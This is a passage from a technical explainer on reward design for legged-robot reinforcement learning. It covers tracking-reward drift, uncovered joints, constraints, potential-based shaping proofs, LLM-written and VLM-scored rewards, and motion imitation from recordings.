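A small loss does not by itself make the robot move. Something else has to make drifting worthwhile, for instance that balancing is easier while stepping slightly forward than while standing still. Let g(v) be the effect of drifting on everything else in the return. Training then maximises

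f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v),

which has the slope

f′(v) = −(2v/σ²) exp(−v²/σ²) + g′(v).

At v = 0 the first part of the slope is zero, so f′(0) = g′(0). If g′(0) is positive, however small, the total reward rises as soon as the robot starts to move, so standing still cannot be the best choice. This is because the benefit of drifting grows in proportion to speed, while the loss in tracking reward is about v²/σ², which is smaller than the benefit at low enough speeds.

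The robot settles where the two slopes balance, at a speed of roughly σ²g′(0)/2. If each extra metre per second adds 0.4 to the rest of the return, that speed is about 0.05 m/s. Halving σ cuts the drift to a quarter but doesn't remove it. It also makes learning harder, because a robot far from its commanded speed then gets almost no extra reward for getting closer.

Bora instead added a penalty term, −λ|v|, active only when the command is to stand. Because |v| has a corner at zero, even the slightest movement loses reward at the full rate λ. The slope of the total reward just above v = 0 is therefore g′(0) − λ, which is negative whenever λ is greater than g′(0). This makes v = 0 only a local maximum, and a large enough gain at some higher speed could still outweigh the penalty. With λ = 1.5, the measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

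The Go1 reward has such a corner built in because its speed term uses exp(−|error|) instead of the squared error. An error of 0.1 m/s reduces that term by 9.5%, whereas it reduces ANYmal's by 4%. Bora's measurements come from one simulated robot and one training seed, but the derivation applies to any reward that uses the squared form.

### A joint that no term covers

A similar argument applies to a joint that the reward leaves out. Its angle q affects the return only through side effects, again written g(q). If g rises steadily in one direction, however slowly, the best angle is at that end of the joint's range.

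This happened to the waist of Bora's humanoid after Bora removed the waist penalty for training on rough terrain, because it came from the configuration of a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then sat at its 45° limit on every step. Yet the training statistics looked better than those of a later, corrected policy, with a mean reward of 27.4 rather than 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of episodes rather than 5.3%. The two reward totals can't have contained the same terms, so they aren't strictly comparable, but an engineer going by the fall rate alone would have chosen the policy with the twisted waist.

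A penalty of μ(q − q₀)², where q₀ is the preferred angle, moves the best angle away from the limit q_max as long as

|g′| < 2μ(q_max − q₀).

With q₀ at zero and a limit of 45° (0.785 radians), μ has to exceed about 0.64 times the slope of g. A quadratic penalty is enough to keep the joint off its stop, but it leaves the joint slightly off centre, for the same reason as with drift. Bora eventually added the waist angle to the command. The robot receives a target between −0.7 and 0.7 radians, which is zero half the time, and earns reward for matching it.

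Bora concludes that the reward should cover every joint the policy controls. The Go1's reward covers all 12 joints with a single term that penalises distance from the standing pose.

### Energy and symmetry

Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, investigated how natural a gait could become from two general principles, low effort and left-right symmetry, without recordings or terms written for a particular body. For a two-legged character walking at 1 m/s, the reward at each step was

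4 − 3 × (speed error) − 0.4 × (size of the joint torques) − (penalties for leaning and veering sideways),

where the 4 is an alive bonus.

Yu and colleagues observe that most designers keep the energy weight low for fear that it will interfere with learning to balance. At a low weight, the term has almost no effect. When Yu and colleagues lowered the weight from 0.4 to 0.1, the character walked, but jerkily and with an average torque of 5.96 in their units. With the higher weights, ordinary PPO typically produced a character that stood still or fell slowly.

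The higher weight does not seem to explain the failure. Before penalties for leaning and veering, a character that walks with an average torque of 2.01, as their best one did, earns 4 − 0.4 × 2.01 = 3.2 per step, while one that stands still earns at most 4 − 3 = 1. The reward favoured calm walking by a wide margin, but PPO failed to find that behaviour.

Yu and colleagues therefore kept the reward unchanged and made the search easier. They attached an invisible spring and damper to the character's pelvis, which kept it from falling sideways and pushed it towards the target speed. They weakened this support each time the character could stay balanced for six seconds and still earn 70% of its fully supported return. They included the return requirement because a character that just stood still might have met the balance requirement. In the end the character walked without support and used about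 a third of the torque of the jerky walker.

The form of the support affected what the character learned. Yu and colleagues also tried placing a wall on either side of the character and moving the walls apart during training. The character learned to lean on a wall, leaned further as the gap widened, and eventually fell.

For symmetry they added a second measure, which is not part of the reward. A symmetric body should respond to a mirrored situation with the mirrored action. If Ψ_o mirrors a state and Ψ_a mirrors an action, the amount by which the policy breaks this rule is

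L_sym(θ) = Σ_i ‖π_θ(s_i) − Ψ_a(π_θ(Ψ_o(s_i)))‖².

The training algorithm minimises 4 × L_sym together with its usual loss. L_sym can't go into the reward because it depends directly on the network's parameters θ. PPO's update rule assumes that changing θ alters the probability of a sequence of actions, but not the reward for that sequence.

Yu and colleagues measured gait symmetry with the index 2|X_L − X_R|/(X_L + X_R), where X_L and X_R are the average torques of the left and right legs. The index is zero for a perfectly even gait. The symmetry loss lowered it from 0.498 to 0.003 for the two-legged character at a run and from 0.069 to 0.008 for a walking humanoid, whose average torque also fell from 7.84 to 6.2. The index does not measure smoothness. The jerky walker scored 0.042, better than the 0.113 of a calmer character trained with support but without the symmetry loss.

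The loss compares actions in mirrored situations, so it still allows an uneven gait when the situation is uneven. For example, a humanoid carrying a 10 kg object in its right hand moved its left side more vigorously to compensate. Seo and colleagues encourage symmetry with mirrored training data, the method Mishra and colleagues tested, and found that it speeds up learning. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their motions still looked worse than animation based on recordings of real movement.

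### Constraints in place of penalties

Even at a weight of 100, a penalty only makes a violation expensive. A constraint states the limit directly:

maximise J(π) subject to C_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k.

C_k is a measured quantity, such as average torque or the share of time a joint spends near its stop, and d_k is the highest value the designer will accept. The standard method gives each constraint a penalty weight, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays within it. The algorithm therefore finds the weight, and the designer only has to choose a limit in physical units, which the motor's data sheet often gives.

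In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained several legged robots of different shapes this way, using two types of constraint and an algorithm designed to add little computation. They tested the controllers on difficult terrain in simulation and on real robots, and report that they had to tune only one reward coefficient. That is far less tuning than 19 weights require, although the designer still has to choose the limits. Such constraints usually apply to averages over simulated episodes, so the robot may still exceed a limit at times. They also don't distinguish between motions within the limits, so which of those motions the robot learns still depends on the reward.

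In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) keep the limits inside the reward but combine them differently. They write each requirement as a condition that must hold throughout the last 30 decisions, or 0.6 seconds, and calculate the margin by which the robot meets or misses it. If a motor's torque limit is 18 Nm, for example, a peak of 15 Nm gives a margin of 3 and a peak of 20 Nm gives −2.

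They then sort the margins into three groups, for safety, command tracking and gait pattern. Within each group they take a weighted average, giving a requirement with margin z_k a weight proportional to e^(−βz_k), so the worst margin counts most when β is large. If a robot tilts too far, the tilt then dominates the score, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum the robot could make up for it by carrying its body well above the minimum height. They add the three group scores in the usual way, so good tracking can still partly make up for poor safety.

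The method also allows different requirements at different speeds. Atasever and colleagues argue that a fixed reward for speed, energy and posture may be enough for one gait, such as a trot, but may not produce separate gaits for slow and fast movement. In simulation, their robot followed commands reliably and matched the intended gait for each speed more consistently than robots trained with hand-written rewards. They set the thresholds from 50 recorded runs of an expert controller for each gait, so the designer needs controllers that already move acceptably.

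### How many terms to use

Seo and colleagues argue for fewer terms and add one only when training fails without it. Their humanoid reward covers:

- tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate
- the height of the swinging foot
- distance from a default pose
- the orientation of the feet, to keep them parallel and stop them crossing
- an alive bonus
- an upright torso
- the rate of change of the actions

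Much of the argument for using fewer reward terms is practical. Testing every combination of three values for each weight would take more than a billion training runs with 19 weights and 19,683 with nine. Nobody tunes a reward this way, but a designer tuning by hand can explore only a small fraction of the combinations for a long reward. Fewer terms also make it easier to tell which one caused a fault.

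The short list of reward terms works partly because other parts of the training setup also shape the robot's behaviour. An episode ends as soon as any part except the feet touches the ground, so several contact penalties are unnecessary. The mirrored data encourages an even gait, and raising the penalties gradually helps the robot to start walking. The default-pose term also covers every joint, so a reward this short need not repeat the waist problem.

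Seo and colleagues used nearly the same reward terms for two humanoid robots and three learning algorithms. This is good evidence that a short reward can be enough, but weaker evidence that a longer one would have done worse. The number of terms probably matters less than whether they cover every joint, direction of drift and type of contact.

### Tuning by trial and error

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving in detail. In eight cases the researchers described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Only one of the ten papers fully specified the reward, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a timestep. Other researchers need all four to be sure they are training on the same problem.

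*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) names two dangers in its subtitle: overfitting and invalid task specifications. A designer overfits a reward by tuning it until one algorithm, with particular settings, learns well. Some of the weights then compensate for that algorithm's weaknesses and may suit another algorithm badly. An invalid specification is a reward that no longer describes the task, even if one algorithm happened to learn something useful from it.

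The energy weight in Yu and colleagues' experiment illustrates how overfitting could arise. A designer who had only ordinary PPO would have found that 0.4 failed and 0.1 worked, and would have kept 0.1 because of a limit of the search, not because of a view about how much effort walking should take. If the same reward were then used with a better search method, it would hardly discourage wasteful motion, even though calm walking was possible.

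Reward weights can also overfit to the simulator. When Fu and colleagues retrained their humanoid with a coarser physics timestep but the same decision rate, measured joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold. The coarser timestep no longer smoothed out the brief spikes in force when a foot lands. An acceleration penalty tuned at the finer timestep would have been about five times as strong at the coarser one.

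Retraining with a second algorithm or a different timestep directly tests for both problems. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes another check, a metric of how closely the reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

### Rewards written or scored by AI models

Large language models can do some of this trial and error. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an influential early example. As Fu and colleagues describe it, a language model writes several versions of the reward code from a description of the task and refines them over a few rounds of testing. The best version then stays fixed throughout training.

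Fu and colleagues ran Eureka on a simulated humanoid as a comparison for their own method. In 150 test episodes from three training runs, the robot stood upright, moved its legs rapidly and ended less than 3 mm from where it started. Eureka's reward included an alive bonus but no penalty for staying in place. The robot earned about 4.7 per step early in training, close to the full bonus of 5. Fu and colleagues tested only one task, and Eureka competes with their method, so the result is weak evidence of how good Eureka's rewards usually are. But it shows that a model can write the same loophole into a reward as a human designer.

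Other systems use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to rate the motion. To test whether such a model could replace a smoothness penalty, Fu and colleagues showed about 100 short clips of a walking humanoid to each of four models: two versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four tended to give higher scores to clips with jerkier motion. The correlation between score and joint acceleration ranged from 0.49 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.66. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models rate large limb movements as confident and small, smooth ones as stiff. Another possible reason is that a still image doesn't show acceleration.

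The clips came from two differently trained policies, one much jerkier than the other, so part of the correlation may reflect some other visible difference between them. In a further test, Fu and colleagues trained a policy for an upright posture and symmetric arm swings, without controlling jerkiness. It had almost five times the joint acceleration of their own policy but scored about the same, 5.01 compared with 4.92 out of 10. The models evidently don't give higher scores for jerkiness itself, but smoothness still has to be measured separately.

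PhySA, Fu and colleagues' method, keeps appearance and smoothness in separate parts of the reward. Every 200,000 steps, GPT-4o scores a 0.4-second clip, and the reward at every step includes a small amount based on a running average of these scores. A separate correction module checks the training statistics at set intervals and changes the penalties on joint effort if progress has stalled. Scoring alone raised joint acceleration by 136%, while the correction module alone lowered it by 29.8%.

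The scoring part could not have taught the robot to move in any particular way, although the 136% figure looks like the result of a robot learning to raise its scores. The amount added to the reward stays the same until the next clip, whatever the robot does in the meantime. An average score of 6, for example, adds 0.05 to every step. Like a change to the alive bonus, this makes staying up slightly more valuable without favouring any posture or gait. In an early trial, GPT-4o gave scores near zero to a humanoid that was still learning to stand, which made every step it survived less valuable, and the robot ended up sitting. In the complete system, removing the scores or changing their weight fourfold had no measurable effect.

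The evidence that PhySA produces smoother motion is also weaker than its main result suggests. In a single training run, joint acceleration was 59.5% lower than with Prompt2Policy, an earlier system that uses a vision-language model as a judge. A repetition with three random seeds found a difference of 7.2%, which was not statistically significant. Joint acceleration was also 26 to 32% lower with PhySA than with plain PPO and two systems that generate reward code, one of them Eureka, but PhySA's robot fell sooner. Even in the run that produced the 59.5% figure, episodes lasted only about 1.9 seconds on average, which is too short to judge a walking gait.

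The improvement did not carry over to other simulators. In Isaac Lab, the difference was 2.2% without adjustment and about 1% after Fu and colleagues multiplied the smoothness term by 50 or 60 to match its original scale. They also tried the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, with an alive bonus copied from the first robot. The bonus required a torso height of at least 1.1 m, but the G1's torso height is only 0.79 m, so it received a penalty at every step instead of the bonus. Correcting the threshold fixed this, but after a search over 38 settings, the average improvement in smoothness was still only 1.7%, which was not significant.

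## Adding guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer may add a reward term, such as a penalty on wasted energy, to change which behaviour earns the most reward. Other terms are meant only to help the agent find the behaviour that already earns the most, but they can still change which behaviour that is, as happened with a simulated bicycle in 1998.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

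Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel* (Randløv, 1998), Randløv reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. An agent that falls this often almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but they did not penalise it for riding away. As a result, the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their description quoted by Klassen (2016) in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

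Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses none for riding away. If it rides 10 m towards the goal and 10 m back, it earns 10 points and ends up where it began. When the goal is 1,000 m away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. A hundred of these loops earn just as much, and the agent can keep going. Riding in a circle with a radius of 20 m brings the bicycle 40 m closer during half of each lap, so each lap earns 40 points.

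The obvious fix is to subtract a point for each metre moved in the wrong direction. The loop then earns 10 − 10 = 0 points.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this repair in 1999. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a number for how promising it is, and adds the following term to the reward each time the agent moves from state s to state s′:

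F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the same discount factor as in the return. By the theorem, adding this term does not change which policies are best.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for episodes of a fixed or variable length. Over T decisions, the discounted sum of the added terms is

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

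Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The agent can't influence Φ(s_0), because it hasn't acted yet. The other term, γ^T Φ(s_T), disappears if the potential is zero where the episode ends. In a task that never ends, it disappears because γ^T shrinks towards zero while Φ stays within fixed bounds.

The returns of all policies that start in the same state therefore shift by the same amount, −Φ(s_0). This preserves the order of the policies, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds however wrong the potential Φ is, and also if Φ changes during training.

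The other half of the theorem is that this form is necessary. If a shaping term depends only on the transition and does not have this form, there is a task in which adding it changes the best policy. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for γ = 1, which is that the term must add up to zero around every closed loop. If some loop has a positive total, there is a task in which going round it earns more reward than finishing. If every loop adds up to zero, the total between two states is the same by any route, like the difference in height between two points on a hill, so that total can serve as the potential.

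The necessity claim covers all possible tasks, so a term that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a tiny bonus may be too small to change which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every reward change that preserves the best policies in a particular task. But a designer usually can't check whether a term qualifies without already knowing the best policy, whereas a potential-based term is safe without that knowledge.

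### The bicycle with a potential

For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance d to the goal. With γ = 1, the added term is d − d′, the distance before the move minus the distance after it. Riding 10 m closer earns 10 points and riding back loses them, so the loop now earns nothing in total. Any route from 1,000 m away to the goal earns exactly 1,000 points.

With γ below 1 the added term is d − γd′, and the loop again collects positive shaping reward but gives the agent no advantage. If γ = 0.99 and a bicycle making one decision per metre starts 100 m from the goal, the added terms over a 20-decision loop have a discounted sum of 100 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) = 18.2. The bicycle is then still 100 m away, and the 100 points of shaping reward available from there are discounted to 81.8 because they come 20 decisions later. The total is 100, the same as for riding straight to the goal. The loop also delays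 the reward for arriving, so it leaves the agent worse off.

The guarantee therefore holds, but individual rewards can have the wrong sign. If the bicycle moves 0.1 m per decision, it earns 1.10 for a step towards the goal and 0.90 for a step away. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that every continuous potential has this problem for small enough steps. A negative potential, such as minus the distance, gives a positive reward for small steps backwards, while a positive potential gives a negative reward for small steps forwards. In either case, a learner that looks only a short way ahead can misjudge whether a step is good.

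### Conditions that practice breaks

The proof requires γ^T Φ(s_T) to vanish, but episodes can end in different states with nonzero potentials. Grześ gives a counterexample in which an agent can enter one of two goals, the first worth 0 and the second worth 100. The goals have potentials of 1,000 and 10, and the starting state has a potential of 0. With shaping, entering the first goal earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the best policy therefore changes from entering the second goal to entering the first.

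Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends solves the problem. Grześ points out that cancelling only the last shaping reward would not solve it, because the states just before the two goals could have equally misleading potentials. The rule also applies when an episode stops at a time limit, and the state where it stops can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

For the bicycle, this means that a fall counts as potential zero, even 700 m from the goal. The step on which it falls then earns 0 − (−700) = 700 points. The shaping rewards therefore total 1,000 points in every episode that starts 1,000 m away, whether the bicycle falls or arrives, so the preference for arriving has to come from the task reward.

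Many training programs treat a time limit as an interruption and add the critic's estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. If the critic was trained on the shaped reward, that estimate is lower by Φ(s_T), which cancels the Φ(s_T) term in the last shaping reward. In these programs, the potential should therefore keep its normal value at a time limit and be zero only at true endings such as falls.

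The guarantee seems to hold even when the potential doesn't depend on the full state. The cancellation works for any sequence of numbers, one per moment, as long as the agent can't influence the first and the last is zero. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise derives the result for potentials that depend on the whole history of an episode, provided that the discounts match and the final potential is zero. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains robot arms with PPO on eight simulated tasks, using a model that scores camera images as the potential. Its warning that the guarantee does not apply, because an image shows only part of the state, seems too pessimistic.

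### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what the added term does to learning. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a little in the direction of the error:

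δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the next action a′.

Consider one learner that starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping term, and another that starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and doesn't. On the first step, the error of the shaped learner is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a).

The other learner's error also contains γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s), because its starting estimates include Φ. The two errors are therefore equal, and both learners change their estimates by the same amount. The same is true at every later step, so their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by comparing estimates within a state therefore behaves identically for both learners. This includes the common rule of usually taking the action with the highest estimate and otherwise taking a random one.

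Potential-based shaping thus acts as a set of starting guesses, which enough experience overrides. The same algebra applies to PPO, where the shaping term in effect adds Φ to the critic's predictions. A good potential leaves the critic less to learn, but the term would change nothing if the critic were already perfect.

The best starting guess is the true value of each state, meaning the highest return the agent can get from there. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues approximated it in a grid world where a move succeeded 80% of the time. They used the negative of the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. For continuous control, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, learn an upper bound on the true values from recorded data, allowing for hidden factors that may have influenced both the actions and the results.

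Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, the time an agent takes to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task.

### Why adding a constant matters

If the designer adds the same constant c to the potential of every state except the final ones, the reward for each step before the last changes by (γ − 1)c. The best policy stays the same, but Müller and Kudenko found that learning can change a great deal.

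One test in a 25-by-25 grid used the true values as the potential, which is the best guidance a potential can give. The agent converged quickly when its estimates started at zero, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. If the initial estimates are too high, every action the agent tries looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it has to try them all. If they are too low, the first action it tries looks best, even if it is bad.

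Müller and Kudenko then tested constants with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, the agent must rock a car back and forth to get it out of a valley, and loses one point per step. They based the potential on the car's speed and tried several constants, with ten training runs for each. The agent solved the task reliably only with no shift or with a shift that added one point per step, which cancels the lost point. The added point gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent earns a point for each step it balances a pole. Shifts that made the reward per step more positive ruined performance there, while no shift or a negative shift worked better than training without shaping.

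Both tasks are small, and in Cart Pole the exact size of the shift mattered little. A shift can also cause problems where episodes end. In a grid world with a penalty on each step, the shift that suited ordinary steps also gave a large positive reward for reaching any final state, including any square where the time limit stopped the agent. In some runs the agent learned the task quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

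### A test on a running humanoid

Most tests of potential-based shaping use grids or simple machines. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested it on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, which had to run at commanded speeds using ten leg joints. They trained it with PPO under three conditions:

- a baseline reward for following commands, with penalties on effort, jerky actions, joint limits and falling
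- the baseline plus three ordinary terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 m and straight, symmetrical legs
- the baseline plus the same three quantities as potentials

Jeon and colleagues ran each condition ten times and compared the runs on the baseline reward alone. The potentials led to a slightly higher return slightly sooner, a gain they call marginal. The variance between runs was also lower, at 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the ordinary terms and 2.025 for the baseline.

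The clearest benefit was easier tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each added term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. The potential-based terms gave similar results across most of this range. Ordinary terms with large weights made the robot give up some of the baseline reward. The term for an upright torso had the strongest effect, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

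With the baseline reward alone, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inwards, and adding the potentials corrected this. That is consistent with the theorem if, as seems likely, the inward-turned gait was not the best policy under the baseline reward. Jeon and colleagues think the robot adopted the gait early because it gave sideways stability, and then kept it even though the robot often fell in fast turns. The potentials seem to have helped training move past this gait to one that scored better.

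The test also departed from the theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that learning was unstable with the discount in the shaping term, so they set γ = 1 there while PPO kept using 0.99. The term they used can be split into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is the proper shaping term. The rest is an ordinary reward for a high potential, at 1% of the weight. With the published weights, this ordinary reward is at most 0.06 per step, compared with 15 for following the commands perfectly. It is probably too small to explain the change in gait, but the experiment doesn't rule that out.

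The guarantee does not cover what a learner achieves in a limited time. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within safety rules, tried an automatically generated potential in a grid world. The potential made learning less stable and led the agent to settle on a worse policy. With a second algorithm, the agent ended up with the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A different form of shaping worked well with both algorithms.

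### What a potential cannot change

An agent can't gain extra reward from a potential by repeating a loop, so potentials are useful for rewarding progress. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converted exploration bonuses into this form, which stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy in two small test environments. The grasping reward for the Lego-stacking arm could take the same form. The arm would then gain reward once for lifting the brick and lose it for dropping the brick, instead of collecting a reward on every step.

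Adding a potential does not remove loops that the task reward itself favours. The CoastRunners boat circled because the game's score made circling the best policy, and a potential would not have changed that. The same is true of the humanoid that drifted forwards when told to stand.

This kind of guidance also can't correct unnatural motion that earns the highest return. Suppose a limping gait has a return of 100 and an even gait has a return of 98. If the designer adds a potential that favours even gaits and equals 5 in the starting state, the returns become 95 and 93. Multiplying the potential by ten makes them 50 and 48, and the limping gait's return remains two points higher at any weight.

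A potential can therefore guide the agent to the intended gait if that gait already earns the most reward. Demonstrations can do this too. If that gait doesn't earn the most, the designer needs reward terms that the theorem doesn't cover, such as ordinary penalties on effort. When two gaits earn almost the same, a potential may influence which one the agent finds first, but the objective doesn't keep the agent on that gait.

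The choice between the two forms therefore depends on whether a term expresses a hint or a requirement. In Jeon and colleagues' test, the ordinary height term kept the robot's body at 0.596 m on average, close to the specified 0.60 m. With the same quantity used as a potential, the robot ran with its body at 0.639 m. That is fine if the target was only meant to get the robot off the ground, but a designer who needs the robot to fit under a low beam should use the ordinary term.

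## Training an agent to follow recorded motion

A recording of good movement can replace many hand-written reward terms, because it contains the timing, posture and coordination that a designer would otherwise have to describe one by one. The most direct way to use a recording is to reward the agent at every moment for matching it. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version that most later work builds on, and is the research behind Robohub's virtual stuntman. Much of the difficulty then shifts from designing the reward to obtaining a recording that suits the robot's body and is physically possible for it to perform.

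### How the reward measures a match

DeepMimic starts from a reference motion, a sequence of target poses from motion capture or an animator. The recorded clips last roughly half a second to five seconds. The policy receives the body's state and a phase, a number that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the clip and identifies the current target pose. The policy sets target angles for the joints' PD controllers 30 times a second.

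The imitation reward is a weighted sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

| Quantity | Weight | Score | Example error | Score for that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.65 | exp(−2 Σ (joint angle error)²) | all 12 joints off by 0.1 radians (6°) | 0.79 |
| Joint velocity | 0.10 | exp(−0.1 Σ (joint velocity error)²) | all 12 joints off by 0.5 radians per second | 0.74 |
| Hands and feet | 0.15 | exp(−40 Σ (distance from target)²) | one foot off by 10 cm | 0.67 |
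| Centre of mass | 0.10 | exp(−10 (distance from target)²) | off by 10 cm | 0.90 |

A character with all four errors at once scores 0.78. If a character also has a task, such as kicking a target, its total reward is 0.7 times the imitation reward plus 0.3 times the task reward.

Each episode starts at a random point in the clip, with the character in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed. The episode ends early if the torso or head touches the ground, and the character earns nothing for the remaining time. Because the imitation scores are never negative, a fall always loses reward, so the method needs no separate alive bonus.

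### Why a backflip needs random starts

If every episode began with the character standing at the start of a backflip, it would have to jump, rotate and land in a single attempt to earn the reward for the later part of the clip. A jump that ended in a fall would earn nothing after the fall, so early attempts would score worse than staying upright. Before ever completing a flip, the character would learn to stay upright instead of jumping.

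Starting episodes at random points lets the policy learn the end of the movement before the beginning. Some episodes begin just before the landing, where the character has little left to do. Others begin upside down in mid-air, where it immediately receives reward for being in the right pose. Once the policy can land from there, the critic predicts a high return for mid-air states, which reinforces jumps that reach them.

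Peng and colleagues removed each rule in turn. They tested the finished policies from a fixed start without early termination, and scaled the returns so that 1 is the highest possible:

| Skill | Both rules | No random starts | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

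Without random starts, the character never learned the backflip. It made a small backwards hop and stayed upright. Its return was only 0.06 lower than with random starts, too small a difference to reveal the failure, probably because it still moved its arms and legs as in the clip and so matched many of the joint angles.

Without early termination, some characters fell over and mimed the movement on the ground. Neither rule made much difference to walking, where the character can reach every part of the cycle by taking ordinary steps. Most of these numbers come from one training run each, so the small differences mean little. However, Peng and colleagues observed the same behaviour in repeated runs.

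### Getting the motion onto the robot

Recorded motion usually comes from motion capture, which tracks points on a performer's body, or from software that estimates poses in ordinary video. The performer's proportions differ from the robot's, so the motion must be adapted to the robot's body, a step called retargeting.

The simplest way to transfer a recorded clip to a different body is to copy the joint angles, as Peng and colleagues did from their 45 kg humanoid to a simulated 170 kg Atlas robot. Policies trained on Atlas with the copied clips reached returns of 0.846 for running and 0.630 for a backflip, while the humanoid's policies, used on Atlas without retraining, reached only 0.013 and 0.014. A recording can therefore be reused on a body where the original policy fails, because training finds new torques for the same movement.

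Copying joint angles causes errors when the robot's limb lengths differ from the performer's. Suppose the performer's hips move forward at 1 m/s and the robot's legs are 20% shorter. With the same joint angles, the robot's standing foot moves backwards relative to the hips at only 0.8 m/s. If the hips keep the recorded speed, the foot slides forward over the floor at 0.2 m/s. Copied angles can also push a foot through the floor, or an arm through a torso wider than the performer's.

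Inverse kinematics, which works out joint angles from the positions that parts of the body should reach, gives more control. Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, used it to transfer motion from a real dog to the Laikago, a four-legged robot. They paired points on the dog's feet and hips with points on the robot, then chose the robot's poses q_t to minimise

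Σ_t [ Σ_i ‖x̂_i(t) − x_i(q_t)‖² + (q̄ − q_t)ᵀ W (q̄ − q_t) ].

Here x̂_i(t) is the recorded position of point i and x_i(q_t) is the position of the matching point on the robot. The last term keeps the pose close to a default pose q̄, with a weight in W for each joint. If the robot cannot reach all the points at once, the formula spreads the error among them, and some of it may end up at a foot that should be still. The formula does not prevent sliding, contact with the floor at the wrong height, or loss of balance.

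Large libraries therefore need filtering. In *SuperMimic*, Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026) started with 142,220 public clips already adapted for the Unitree G1 humanoid. They removed 12,553 whose names mentioned objects such as stairs, chairs or ladders, then checked the geometry of the rest. They looked for body parts 12 cm below the floor, or 8 cm below it for most of the clip. They also looked for a robot staying almost still with both feet more than 2 cm above the floor for at least half a second.

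The geometric checks removed only 153 more clips, partly because the limits are loose. A foot 5 cm below the floor passes, and none of the checks detects sliding. A simulated robot can't follow such errors exactly, so the policy has to compromise between the recording and the physics. A small slide in a clip may lower the reward only slightly, but it can also train the robot to drag its foot.

### From a real dog to a real robot

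After adapting the dog's motion to the Laikago, Peng and colleagues trained a policy in simulation with rewards much like DeepMimic's. The policy received target poses from four future moments, up to one second ahead, instead of a phase, which let it prepare for a hop or a turn. A filter smoothed its commands before they reached the joints.

To cope with differences between simulation and reality, they varied the simulator's physical parameters μ and gave the policy a short code z describing them. A policy can become brittle if it relies on this code being exact, since no setting of the simulator may match the real robot. They therefore trained the policy and the encoder, which is the network that produces z, to maximise

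E[return] − β E[ KL( E(z | μ) ‖ ρ(z) ) ].

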